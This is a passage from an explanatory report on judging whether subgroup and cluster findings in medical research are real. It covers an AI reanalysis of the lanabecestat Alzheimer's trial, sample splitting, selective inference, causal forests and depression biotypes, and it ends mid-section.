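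This scale deserves particular weight because Wessels and colleagues list it as the trial's primary outcome, chosen in advance to decide whether the drug worked. CDR-SOB was a secondary outcome. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (Welchman and Kourtzi, 2025) calls CDR-SOB the original primary endpoint, perhaps because of an earlier version of the trial plan. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the findings, *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines*, gives the 46% figure but does not mention the second scale.

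### The case for the finding

The reanalysis has several strengths. Vaghari and colleagues trained the model on people outside AMARANTH, rather than searching AMARANTH for patients who had responded well. They gave the model only measurements taken before treatment, so it could not learn which patients would later do well on the drug. The scores were similar across the three treatment arms at the start. A second type of statistical analysis gave similar results.

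The difference also has a plausible mechanism. Amyloid builds up early in Alzheimer's disease, before much of the damage to brain cells. The drug lowered amyloid in both groups, and by more in rapid progressors, but only slow progressors showed any sign of benefit. Vaghari and colleagues suggest that rapid progressors received the drug too late. They point to lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, which slowed decline by 27% in a trial of people with early disease.

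Vaghari and colleagues also offer weaker evidence that the drug slowed the disease. By week 104, 60% of slow progressors on placebo had moved into the rapid group, compared with 33% of those on 50 mg. But amyloid has the largest weight in the model's score, and lanabecestat lowers amyloid, so the drug would improve the score even if it did nothing for patients' memory.

They also calculate that a new trial of slow progressors would need only 82 patients per arm, compared with 762 for slow and rapid progressors together. This assumes that the observed effect is the true one. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many patients, or 328 per arm. A new trial should plan for a smaller effect, because significant effects in small groups tend to be overestimates.

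Welchman and Kourtzi acknowledge that the analysis was post hoc, meaning that nobody had planned it when the trial began, and that future trials should define the subgroup in advance. Kourtzi, the reanalysis's senior author, is chief scientific officer of Prodromic, the company behind the technology, and Welchman works there too. Four of the reanalysis's seven authors are current or former employees of AstraZeneca, one of the drug's developers. These interests add to the case for an independent test, though they do not make the result wrong.

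### Evidence from other trials

The closest thing to a second test is DAYBREAK-ALZ, a trial of the same two doses in 1,722 patients with mild Alzheimer's dementia. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled and Delayed-Start Study of LY3314814* (2019), patients on 50 mg scored 0.21 points better than those on placebo on ADAS-Cog13 at week 78 (p = 0.90). Patients on 20 mg scored 2.51 points worse (p = 0.13). We can learn little about slow progressors from these results, because the register reports them for all patients together. The trial also stopped early, and only 76 patients completed it.

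Evidence from a similar drug counts against the proposed mechanism. Merck tested verubecestat, which blocks the same enzyme, in people who had memory problems and high amyloid but not yet dementia. If such drugs help when given early, these patients should have benefited. Instead, those on the higher dose worsened by 2.02 points on CDR-SOB over two years, compared with 1.58 on placebo (p = 0.01). Lanabecestat could differ from verubecestat, but blocking this enzyme early clearly does not always help.

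Alzheimer's researchers have also taken a promising subgroup from failed trials and tested it in a new one. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that researchers combined the patients with mild disease from two failed trials of solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid. In that subgroup, the drug appeared to slow cognitive decline by 34%. Its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, then ran a third trial, EXPEDITION3, in about 2,000 patients with mild disease. Decline was about 11% slower with the drug, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

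Nobody has yet reported such a trial of lanabecestat in patients chosen by the model. *Turning failure into success*, a 2026 paper, applies a different way of grouping patients to AMARANTH, but calls this a conceptual experiment.

### Judging the claim with ICEMAN

Researchers led by Stefan Schandelmaier published the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN) in 2020. An effect modifier is a feature that changes how well a treatment works, such as age or, here, the model's score. For a single randomised trial, ICEMAN has five main questions, each answered on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". A "no" lowers the credibility of the claim that the feature changes the treatment's effect.

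1. *Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?* Definitely no. Many Alzheimer's researchers already believed that earlier treatment works better, but the analysis was post hoc and Vaghari and colleagues cite no earlier plan that predicted this result.
2. *Does earlier evidence support the difference?* Probably no. Trials of amyloid antibodies offer indirect support, but the verubecestat trial, which tested a much more similar drug, points the other way.
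3. *Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?* Probably no. ICEMAN treats chance as a likely explanation when the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, and the overall test gave about 0.03. The rough figure of 0.003 for the higher dose is stronger, but it singles out the dose, visit and scale with the most favourable result.
4. *Did the researchers test only a few effect modifiers, or allow for the number they tested?* Unclear, which ICEMAN groups with "probably no". Vaghari and colleagues report only one, the model's score, but do not state whether they tried others.
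5. *If the effect modifier is continuous, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cut-offs?* Probably yes. The limits of 0 and 1 came from the research volunteers and not from the trial's results. An analysis using the full range of scores would have been better, because it would show whether the benefit fades steadily as the score rises.

Under ICEMAN's guidance, one "definitely no" usually limits a claim to moderate credibility. The claim that lanabecestat works better in slow progressors has one, plus three more answers that count against it, so low credibility is a fair rating. If enough DAYBREAK-ALZ patients had the necessary scans, researchers could check the claim with little work by applying the unchanged model to those patients, with the dose, visit and scale chosen in advance.

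## Can the data that suggested a subgroup also test it?

An ordinary statistical test is not a fair check of a subgroup if it uses the same patient data that suggested the subgroup. In the subgroup with the largest apparent benefit, part of that benefit is usually due to luck, and the same luck makes the test result look stronger. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statisticians Senn and Harrell, who compare this practice to a gambler writing "first past the post" on the betting slip instead of a horse's name, and collecting the winnings whichever horse wins.

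The AMARANTH reanalysis avoided testing a subgroup on the data that suggested it, because its model was trained on data from people outside the trial. Researchers often have only one trial, so they have to look for subgroups in some of its patients and test those subgroups in the rest, or adjust their calculations to account for the search.

### How picking the best subgroup inflates its effect

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 5 points in everyone. A trial gives the drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and their blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers divide the patients into 20 equal groups, each with 50 people on the drug and 50 on placebo. The standard error of the estimated effect in each group is 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3 points.

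If a computer simulated this trial many times, the best of the 20 groups would show an average reduction of 10.6 points, more than twice the true effect of 5 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and with a standard deviation of 3 points, that gives 5 + 1.87 × 3 = 10.6. The exaggeration grows as researchers divide the same 2,000 patients into more groups.

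| Number of groups | Patients per group | Average reduction in the best group | Average reduction in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 40 | 15.7 | −5.7 |

With 50 groups, the drug seems to have three times its usual effect in one group and to raise blood pressure in another. A new trial in either group would show a reduction in blood pressure of about 5 points.

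Real searches can cover far more groups. In *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026) formed 1,408 overlapping subgroups from 19 features in data that imitate a heart disease trial. They measured how many standard errors each subgroup's effect lay from the overall effect and took the largest distance. They then created many versions of the data in which the drug works equally well in everyone, and counted how often the largest distance was at least as great as the original one. This accounts for all 1,408 subgroups, but it doesn't correct the exaggeration in the most extreme subgroup's estimated effect.

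### Searching in one part of the data and testing in another

Sample splitting removes the exaggeration by testing the subgroup in patients who played no part in the search.

1. Researchers randomly divide the patients into a search part and a test part before looking at any results.
2. They search the first part as widely as they like and write down one rule, such as "over 65 with high blood sugar".
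3. They apply the unchanged rule to the test part.
4. They estimate the treatment effect in that group and use an interaction test to compare it with the effect in everyone else.

In the blood-pressure example, the winning group would show the correct average reduction of 5 points in the test part. The split no longer provides this protection if researchers adjust the rule after seeing the test result, or try several random splits and report the most favourable.

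Researchers can also build the split into a new trial. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (Xi, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes the adaptive signature design, in which the trial plan fixes the modelling procedure in advance. Researchers use data from some participants to train a model that defines the group likely to benefit, then test the drug in the remaining participants who belong to that group.

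A causal tree groups patients using yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 65, chosen to make the treatment effects differ as much as possible between groups. Estimating the effects from the same patients exaggerates those differences. An "honest" tree therefore uses half of the patients to choose the questions and the other half to estimate the effects. A causal forest averages the results of many such trees.

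Honesty protects the estimates within each tree, but not a group that researchers choose afterwards from the forest's predictions. In *Therapeutic target of high fresh frozen plasma to red blood cell ratio*, a study of transfusions after severe injury, the researchers therefore grew 5,000 honest trees from patients treated in 2019 to 2021, then checked the high-benefit group in patients from 2022 and 2023.

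### Ranking held-out patients by predicted benefit

Sorted-group analysis tests a model's whole ranking of patients instead of a single rule. Researchers train a model on part of a trial, use it to predict how much each held-out patient would benefit, and sort those patients into fifths from highest to lowest predicted benefit. In each fifth, they ignore the predictions and compare what happened to treated and untreated patients:

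Effect in group S = (sum of outcomes of treated patients in S) / n₁ − (sum of outcomes of untreated patients in S) / n₀

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated patients in the group. The standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure by 12 points in the top fifth and 1 point in the bottom fifth, but the held-out patients show a reduction of 5 points in both. The two estimates of 5 points are sound even though the model's predictions were wrong.

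Kosuke Imai and Michael Li worked out confidence intervals for these estimates that hold however poor the model is. As Imai explains in *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Imai, Rosenblum and Rothmann, 2022), the method relies only on random assignment to treatment and random sampling of patients. In simulations, the intervals performed reasonably well with as few as 100 patients. The method guarantees a fair estimate for the groups that the model forms, but not that those groups differ or that the top fifth contains the patients who benefit most. Trial participants are rarely a random sample of all patients with a disease, so the guarantee may not extend to everyone a doctor sees.

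Comparing the top 10%, 20% and 30% of patients and reporting whichever group did best is another search of the data. Li and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, provide confidence bands that are valid for every cut-off at once. They applied the method to a trial in late-stage prostate cancer and found a relatively large share of "exceptional responders".

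### What splitting costs, and what newer methods recover

Splitting the data leaves fewer patients for the test. A test with 80% power in all the patients has 51% power in half of them and 37% in a third. The search also has fewer patients, so it is more likely to pick the wrong group. Müller and colleagues point out that if that group fails the test, the researchers have nothing to report.

*Cross-fitting* recovers much of this loss. Researchers divide the patients into, say, five parts, train a model on four and make predictions for the fifth. They repeat this until every patient has a prediction from a model trained without them, so all the patients contribute to the final estimates. But the result describes the average performance of five slightly different models, rather than the performance of one fixed rule that a hospital could adopt. Imai and Li's method can account for the random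 splits.

*Selective inference* uses all the data both to search for a subgroup and to test it, but corrects the p-value for the search. Suppose the best of several independent groups has an effect 2.5 standard errors above the trial's average, and the runner-up's is 2.3 above. An ordinary one-sided test of the best group gives a p-value of 0.006. To correct for having picked the best group, researchers consider only cases in which its effect exceeds the runner-up's 2.3. Chance alone would produce an effect of 2.5 or higher in 58% of those cases, so the corrected p-value is 0.58. The corrected p-value is large when the top two groups have similar effects, even if both truly benefit more than average. Bi and colleagues, discussing similar tests for patient clusters, add that the guarantee applies only to a specified search procedure and fails if researchers keep changing their analysis.

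In *Controlled subgroup selection*, researchers first choose a target, which is the minimum benefit they want, such as a 5-point reduction in blood pressure, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The two methods that Müller and colleagues describe then use data from all the patients to find a group in which, with 95% confidence, the expected benefit is above the target for every type of patient, not just on average across the group.

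Both methods rely on an assumption about how benefit varies. One requires a regression model of the right form, and the other requires that the expected benefit never fall as a chosen measurement rises. Earlier work proved that some assumption is unavoidable with continuous measurements, because a method that controlled errors under every possible pattern would often select almost nobody. Researchers must also name a small set of measurements in advance.

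*Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (Gui, Small and Ren, 2026) presents a method for finding subgroups in records of ordinary care. Researchers match treated people with similar untreated people. During the search, they can see how much outcomes differ between matched people, but for some matches they can't see who did better. They use this hidden information to control the false discovery rate. The method found more subgroups than its competitors in data on college education and earnings, but Gui and colleagues did not test it on a medical dataset.

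### Modelling by risk or by effect

Researchers can also search less. The 2020 Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement, written by an expert panel, distinguishes two ways to model differences in benefit.

In *risk modelling*, researchers predict each patient's risk of the outcome that the treatment aims to prevent, then compare treatment with control at different levels of risk. They examine only the risk score, and they do not choose it based on which patients seemed to benefit more from the treatment. They also have good reason to expect the treatment to save more lives per 100 patients when risk is high, as with the drug that prevents a quarter of deaths.

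In *effect modelling*, researchers predict the treatment effect itself, using interaction terms or methods such as causal forests. This can reveal differences that a risk score misses but requires a much wider search. The panel recommended risk modelling whenever a trial shows an overall effect, and effect modelling when researchers already know or strongly suspect which features change the effect.

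*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement. In one example of risk modelling, researchers reanalysed a trial of the blood thinner apixaban in people with cancer. The drug roughly halved the rate of blood clots overall. But patients with a predicted risk below 8%, who made up two thirds of the trial, got no benefit and had more bleeding.

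The reviewers judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible (87%), compared with 10 of 31 from effect models (32%). The scoring explains part of that gap. The reviewers used criteria adapted from ICEMAN, which favour a single feature chosen in advance, and one of them, David Kent, helped to write the PATH statement.

Effect modelling sometimes does better than risk modelling. In an analysis of six trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, an effect model predicted no benefit for nearly half of the patients, who had low levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. In further trials, the effect model outperformed the risk model, which did not include that protein.

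### The WATCH workflow

Drug companies often look for subgroups before they have data to test them, for instance when deciding whom to enrol in the next trial. *WATCH* (Sechidis, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a four-step workflow for such searches.

1. *Plan.* Before the analysis begins, the team lists the features to examine, usually no more than 10 to 15. It rates the existing evidence that each one changes the treatment effect as none, low, moderate or high, and records the expected direction where the evidence is moderate or high.
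2. *Prepare the data.* Analysts check for missing values and near-duplicate measurements without looking at how treatment effects vary.
3. *Explore.* They assess how strong the evidence is that the effect varies at all, which features are most closely linked to it, and how it changes with those features.
4. *Discuss.* Statisticians and medical experts compare the findings with the ratings from the first step.

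A simulated trial of 500 patients shows why the last step matters. Only two of its 30 features changed the treatment effect, and the differences were fairly large, yet the overall test for variation gave a p-value of 0.084. The analysis ranked one of the true features first and the other fourth, and the strongest apparent interaction involved a feature that did not change the treatment effect.

Statisticians disagree about whether to stop searching for subgroups when the overall test gives a weak result. Xi and colleagues stop, but *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) continues the search because most trials have too little power for the test to rule out real differences. Continuing makes sense for a company deciding what to measure in its next trial, but stopping is safer when the result would determine who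 gets treated.

WATCH produces ideas that still need testing. Sechidis, Sun and colleagues advise companies that pick a subgroup for a new trial to use *shrinkage*, which pulls extreme estimates towards the overall effect. Otherwise the company may expect too large a benefit and enrol too few patients.

### Two reanalyses from 2026

TRANSFORM-HF compared two diuretics, torsemide and furosemide, in 2,859 people leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure. *Torsemide Is a More Appropriate Oral Loop Diuretic* reports that 26.1% of the torsemide group and 26.2% of the furosemide group died. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Cardiovascular Trials*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) then searched more than 50 features for differences in benefit.

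Torsemide looked better in patients who had no atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), lower levels of a hormone that signals heart strain, and no earlier use of similar diuretics. The estimated advantage was up to 0.49, on a scale where zero means no difference, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 1.04. Furosemide looked better in patients with the opposite features, with an estimate of −0.40 (−0.78 to −0.05). Tong and colleagues rightly call the findings exploratory, but they stress that the features dividing the groups were statistically significant. A decision tree chooses its dividing points because they separate patients, so their significance is weak evidence.

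The second reanalysis also examined whether using the differences would improve treatment. In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials*, Minoccheri, Tesic and colleagues (2026) studied 561 people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The trial had randomly assigned them to placebo or to the drug ustekinumab every 8 or 12 weeks. The researchers wanted to know whether adding measurements from colonoscopy videos to routine information, such as age, symptoms, and blood and stool tests, would help doctors choose among these options.

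A test linked the video measurements to differences in the drug's estimated benefit over placebo (z = 8.28, p < 0.001). But the test used the model's predictions of benefit, not patients' outcomes. Those predictions were based partly on the video measurements, so a strong link was likely whether or not the measurements predicted actual benefit.

Minoccheri and colleagues then estimated what percentage of patients would be in remission at week 44 if doctors followed the model's advice. For the choice between ustekinumab and placebo, the estimate was 33.0% with the video measurements and 30.5% without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.6 to +6.6 percentage points, so the video measurements showed no clear gain.

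For the choice among all three options, the estimates depended heavily on which patients the researchers used.

| Information used | Remission, same patients | Remission, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and video measurements | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Routine measurements only | 60.5% | 36.8% |

Testing the models on the patients they were trained on made both look far better than they were. In held-out patients, adding the video measurements appeared to make decisions worse, although the interval for that difference just included zero (−13.3 to +0.4 points). These results compare two personalised rules, so they do not show whether either is better than giving everyone ustekinumab every 8 weeks.

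Minoccheri and colleagues also describe a simple subgroup comparison as validation. Ustekinumab raised the remission rate by 14.6 percentage points in patients with high calprotectin, a stool marker of bowel inflammation, and by 5.4 points in the rest. But the team chose calprotectin because it ranked highly in a model built on data from the same trial. The published intervals also imply a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference, so the comparison adds little evidence that the drug works better in patients with high calprotectin.

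### How often do the findings hold up in other patients?

Sechidis, Sun and colleagues write that subgroup findings are rarely replicated. One of the largest evaluations of machine-learning methods supports that view. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) applied 17 methods to two trials of early aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in all. They tested each method on held-out patients from the same trial and on patients from the other trial, and none passed either test reliably.

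The table shows how four of the methods performed within one trial. The score is roughly how often a model correctly ranks two patients by benefit, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Patients who trained the model | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for treated and untreated patients | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Separate logistic regressions for treated and untreated patients | 0.541 | 0.502 |
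| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

Aspirin may work about equally well in most stroke patients, in which case even a perfect method would have found no differences in benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore also simulated data with real differences. Logistic regression recovered them, while causal forests did poorly. But regression had an advantage because the simulated data followed a logistic formula.

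Results can change even without new patients. Selby and colleagues describe two teams that used causal forests on the same two blood-pressure trials, but only one team found differences in benefit. In another reanalysis, starting the algorithm with different random numbers changed the conclusion.

The evidence is more encouraging for the few models that researchers have tested elsewhere. Only 10 of the 41 effect-modelling reports in the review did this, and the reviewers judged the findings of nine of them credible. In one, a model trained on a trial of oxygen targets for patients on ventilators predicted who would do better with higher or lower oxygen, and the difference reappeared in a second trial (p = 0.02). But nine out of ten probably overstates the usual success rate, because researchers may be less likely to publish a failed test. Some of the tests used observational records or a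 separate part of the original trial instead of a second trial.

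## Are the clusters real?

Patient clusters are harder to validate than predictions because nobody knows which cluster a patient truly belongs to, according to *Validation of cluster analysis results* (Ullmann, 2021). Researchers can test a claimed subgroup effect more directly, by comparing what happened to treated and untreated patients.

### How a clustering algorithm works

A widely used method called *k-means* treats each patient as a point, with similar patients close together.

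1. Researchers choose the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting points, usually at random.
2. It assigns each patient to the nearest point.
3. It moves each point to the average position of the patients assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no patient changes cluster.

*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every patient in a separate cluster and keeps merging the two most similar clusters. Researchers decide where to stop.

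Neither method checks whether the data contain separate groups. *Phenotype clustering in health care*, a review for doctors, notes that all clustering methods share this weakness. Suppose 200 people have blood pressures that follow a single bell curve, with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 15. If researchers run k-means with two clusters, it will cut the data near 130 and return groups averaging about 142 and 118. There is no gap between the groups, and more people have blood pressures near the cut than anywhere else, but the groups may look like two types of patient.

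Researchers often choose the number of clusters with a score such as the *silhouette index*. For each patient, they calculate the average distance to the rest of the patient's own cluster (a) and to the nearest other cluster (b):

Silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A silhouette score near 1 means that a patient fits clearly into one cluster, and a score near 0 means that the patient lies on the border between two. Researchers average the scores for two clusters, three clusters and so on, then pick the number of clusters with the highest average. But the score can only be calculated for two or more clusters, so this method always picks at least two, even when the patients don't form separate groups. Chicco (2025) compared six common scores and noted that no standard exists for choosing among them.

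### Four "biotypes" of depression

In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale and colleagues (2017) reported that patients with depression fall into four biological types. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to measure how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The four types had different symptoms and responded differently to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain.

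The researchers found the types in 220 patients, in three steps.

1. They started with about 35,000 connections between brain regions and kept the 178 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms.
2. They used *canonical correlation analysis*, which gives each connection and each symptom a weight. Every patient then has a brain score and a symptom score, and the method chooses the weights that make these two scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of scores that are unrelated to the earlier ones.
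3. They ran hierarchical clustering on the first two brain scores and settled on four clusters, mainly because a measure of separation was highest at four.

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the same steps to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. The first two pairs of scores had correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, and the patients seemed to divide best into three clusters. Dinga and colleagues then tested whether the analysis would give similar results in data with no real correlations or clusters.

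### Testing the correlations

A *permutation test* shuffles the data to remove any real link, then repeats the analysis to see what chance produces.

1. Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients, so that each brain scan was paired with someone else's symptoms.
2. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the choice of the 150 connections that correlated most strongly with symptoms.
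3. They recorded the correlations.
4. They did this 1,999 times and calculated how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as high as the real data.

The first pair of scores had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that 64% of the shuffled datasets matched or beat its correlation of 0.99. The second pair had a p-value of 0.99. A standard formula, which Drysdale and colleagues had relied on, gave p < 0.0001 for the same data because it didn't account for the researchers having picked the connections for their correlation with symptoms.

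The correlations were so high because the analysis had almost as many variables as patients. If the 150 connections were random numbers, the best weighting of them would still correlate at about 0.9 with any one symptom in 187 patients. Choosing the connections from 37,675 candidates and weighting the symptoms as well pushes the correlation closer to 1. Textbooks recommend 10 to 42 patients per variable for this method, and Dinga and colleagues estimate that the biotype analysis had about 1.3.

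They also ran cross-validation, each time choosing the connections and weights again using data from nine tenths of the patients. In the remaining tenth, the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07, so the link had disappeared.

### Testing the clusters

To test the clusters, Dinga and colleagues compared them with clusters from artificial data that had no separate groups.

1. They measured how widely the two brain scores varied and how closely they were related.
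2. They drew 187 artificial patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same properties.
3. They ran the clustering algorithm on these patients and recorded the best separation it achieved.
4. They repeated this many times and calculated how often the artificial data gave clusters at least as well separated as the real ones.

The three clusters found in the real data had a silhouette index of 0.34 (p = 0.19). Their variance ratio, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, had a p-value of 0.45. An algorithm would therefore often find clusters at least this clear in a single continuous distribution of patients.

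A third test examined *cluster stability*, or whether patients stay in the same clusters when the data change slightly. Dinga and colleagues repeated the analysis 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time. Removing a single person changed the weights greatly and moved other patients between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had also tested stability, but they resampled the patients only after choosing the connections and calculating the scores, the steps that proved unstable in the Dutch data.

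Stable clusters can still be artificial. If the patients' data points form one long, thin cloud, an algorithm may split it in the same place every time. Researchers need both a stability test and a comparison with data that have no groups.

### What the replication did not settle

The original patients were all in an active episode of depression that had resisted treatment, but a quarter of the Dutch patients had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30% were not actively depressed when scanned. The Dutch patients rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians rated them in the original study. The Dutch scans came from four sites with different average severity, and correcting for site may have removed some real signal. Leaving out the patients who had only anxiety led to similar conclusions, but Dinga and colleagues do not present their work as a direct replication.

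The original study also had evidence that the Dutch one did not test. Drysdale and colleagues assigned 92 further patients to the four types using only their brain scans, and the symptoms of each type were similar to those in the original patients. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen if brain connections and symptoms were unrelated. But the two could be related without there being four separate types, because both could vary smoothly across patients.

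Whether patients fall into distinct types or vary continuously matters for treatment. If patients of one type have an 80% chance of improving and patients of another have a 20% chance, two nearly identical patients on either side of the border would get very different forecasts. Dinga and colleagues recommend continuous scores instead, which keep more information and let doctors move the cut-off as evidence accumulates, as they have done with blood pressure.

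Their study shows that the method can produce near-perfect correlations and tidy clusters from data with no detectable link, so such results are poor evidence on their own. It does not prove that the biotypes are false.

### Biotype research from 2024 to 2026

The criticism has changed how researchers work. Several members of the original team co-wrote *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024), which lists overfitting, scanner artefacts and small samples as problems for the field.

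*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported six biotypes in 801 patients, using only 41 brain measures chosen on the basis of earlier theory. The team ran the tests that Dinga and colleagues had proposed. The clusters were better separated than clusters from a single bell-shaped distribution (p = 0.016) and from shuffled data (p < 0.0001).

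These results are much stronger than the Dutch ones, but they do not establish six distinct types. The average silhouette index was only 0.065, so the clusters overlap heavily and a typical patient is barely closer to their own cluster than to the next one. A significant result shows only that the data do not fit a single bell-shaped distribution, which could also happen if the data were lopsided but had no separate groups.

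Tozzi and colleagues measured stability with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when two groupings of the same patients are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index was above 0.75 when they left out one patient but 0.35 when they left out a fifth of the patients. Many patients would therefore have been assigned to a different biotype if the study had recruited somewhat different people.

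The choice of six clusters was also partly a judgement, because every solution with five or more clusters passed the significance tests. Tozzi and colleagues chose six partly because it produced a cluster they had predicted, whose members had low activity in brain circuits for cognitive control. That cluster contained 15 of the 801 patients.

The same laboratory has begun to test treatments in a "cognitive biotype". Stanford Medicine (2024) describes a study of magnetic stimulation in 43 veterans, 26 of whom had this biotype. Those 26 improved on tests of cognitive control, and their weak brain connections recovered. However, people selected for an unusually low measurement tend to score closer to average the next time, even without treatment. Only a comparison with similar veterans who did not receive the stimulation could show how much of the recovery the treatment caused.

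Kashiwagi, Tokuda and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable stratification based on thalamo–somatomotor functional connectivity predicts responses to antidepressants*, looked for subtypes that hold up across hospitals. They clustered the patients in each of two Japanese datasets from different sites, with 317 patients in all after quality checks. They then used the rule learned from one dataset to sort the patients in the other and measured how well the two groupings agreed. This is a demanding test, but they tried many versions of the analysis and kept the one with the best agreement. Because they used both datasets to choose that version, an unbiased estimate of the agreement would require a third.

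Among the 103 patients with the necessary data, the subtypes also differed in how much patients improved on a common type of antidepressant. All 103 took this type of drug, so the subtypes may be prognostic rather than predictive, meaning one group might have recovered faster on any treatment. Several of the researchers work for Shionogi, a drug company.

Studies still differ on how many types of depression there are. A 2024 review, *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, lists brain-scan studies that found two, three or four types, some with opposing results about symptoms. Three papers from 2026 are similarly inconsistent.

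- *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* reports two subtypes, found in a large international dataset and checked in five others.
- *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three, in each of two datasets.
- *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* found that both two and three clusters passed the comparison with a single bell-shaped distribution, in its original patients and in a replication set.

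These studies measured different things, so their results need not match. But if depression had a few sharply separated types, different methods would probably have begun to agree on them. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) offers one explanation for the disagreement, that several different brain profiles may produce the same symptoms.

### Why clusters always differ on the variables that formed them

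Many papers list the clusters' average measurements with a p-value beside each one. If the algorithm used those measurements to form the clusters, the p-values mean almost nothing. In the earlier example, k-means split 200 people, whose blood pressures came from a single bell curve, into groups averaging 142 and 118. An ordinary test gives this 24-point difference a standard error of 1.3, so the groups differ by about 19 standard errors, when 2 is enough for significance. The test is valid only if the groups were formed without using blood pressure, but k-means formed them by separating high values from low ones.

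Sample splitting gives a fair test of a subgroup effect, but it does not solve this problem. If researchers found the cut at 130 in half of the people and applied it to the other half, they would still be sorting the second half by their own blood pressures, and the two groups would again differ by about 24 points.

Selective inference can correct this test, as it can the p-value of a subgroup. Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten developed a version for hierarchical clustering that compares the observed difference only with differences in datasets where the algorithm would have produced the same two clusters. In the blood-pressure example, any such dataset would show a large difference, so 24 points would no longer look surprising.

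*Data thinning* splits each patient's measurements rather than the patients. Suppose a patient visited the emergency department 12 times. The researchers assign each visit to pile A or pile B by tossing a coin. They do the same for every patient, form clusters using the pile A counts and compare the clusters using the pile B counts. If the visits follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate, chance variation in the pile A counts is unrelated to chance variation in the pile B counts.

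For a measurement that follows a bell curve, the researchers generate a random number with the same variance. They add it to the measurement to make one copy and subtract it to make another. The covariance of the copies is the measurement's variance minus the random number's, which is zero, so the copies are independent.

Both repairs depend on assumptions about the data. Emergency visits, for example, tend to come in bursts, so the two piles would still be related and the test would find too many differences. A significant result also does not prove that patients fall into separate types. People have lasting differences in blood pressure, so a fair test that treats only day-to-day variation as chance will find a difference between the upper and lower halves of patients, even if their blood pressures form one smooth range.

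Comparing clusters on an outcome the algorithm didn't use, such as later strokes, avoids the circularity of testing them on the data that formed them, but it still doesn't show that the clusters are real. Stroke risk rises steadily with blood pressure, so if the algorithm divides people by blood pressure, the group with higher pressure will have more strokes wherever the dividing line falls. A difference in outcomes shows only that the measurements used for clustering are related to those outcomes.

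### Clusters created by billing and record-keeping

Clusters in health records can be stable, well separated and statistically significant, yet reflect differences in how the records are kept rather than differences between patients. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 people with diabetes, and 40 at each hospital also have kidney disease. One hospital is paid more for complicated cases and records the kidney disease in 36 patients, while the other records it in 12. An algorithm might find a cluster of 48 people with "diabetes and kidney disease", three quarters of them from the first hospital, although the disease is equally common at both.

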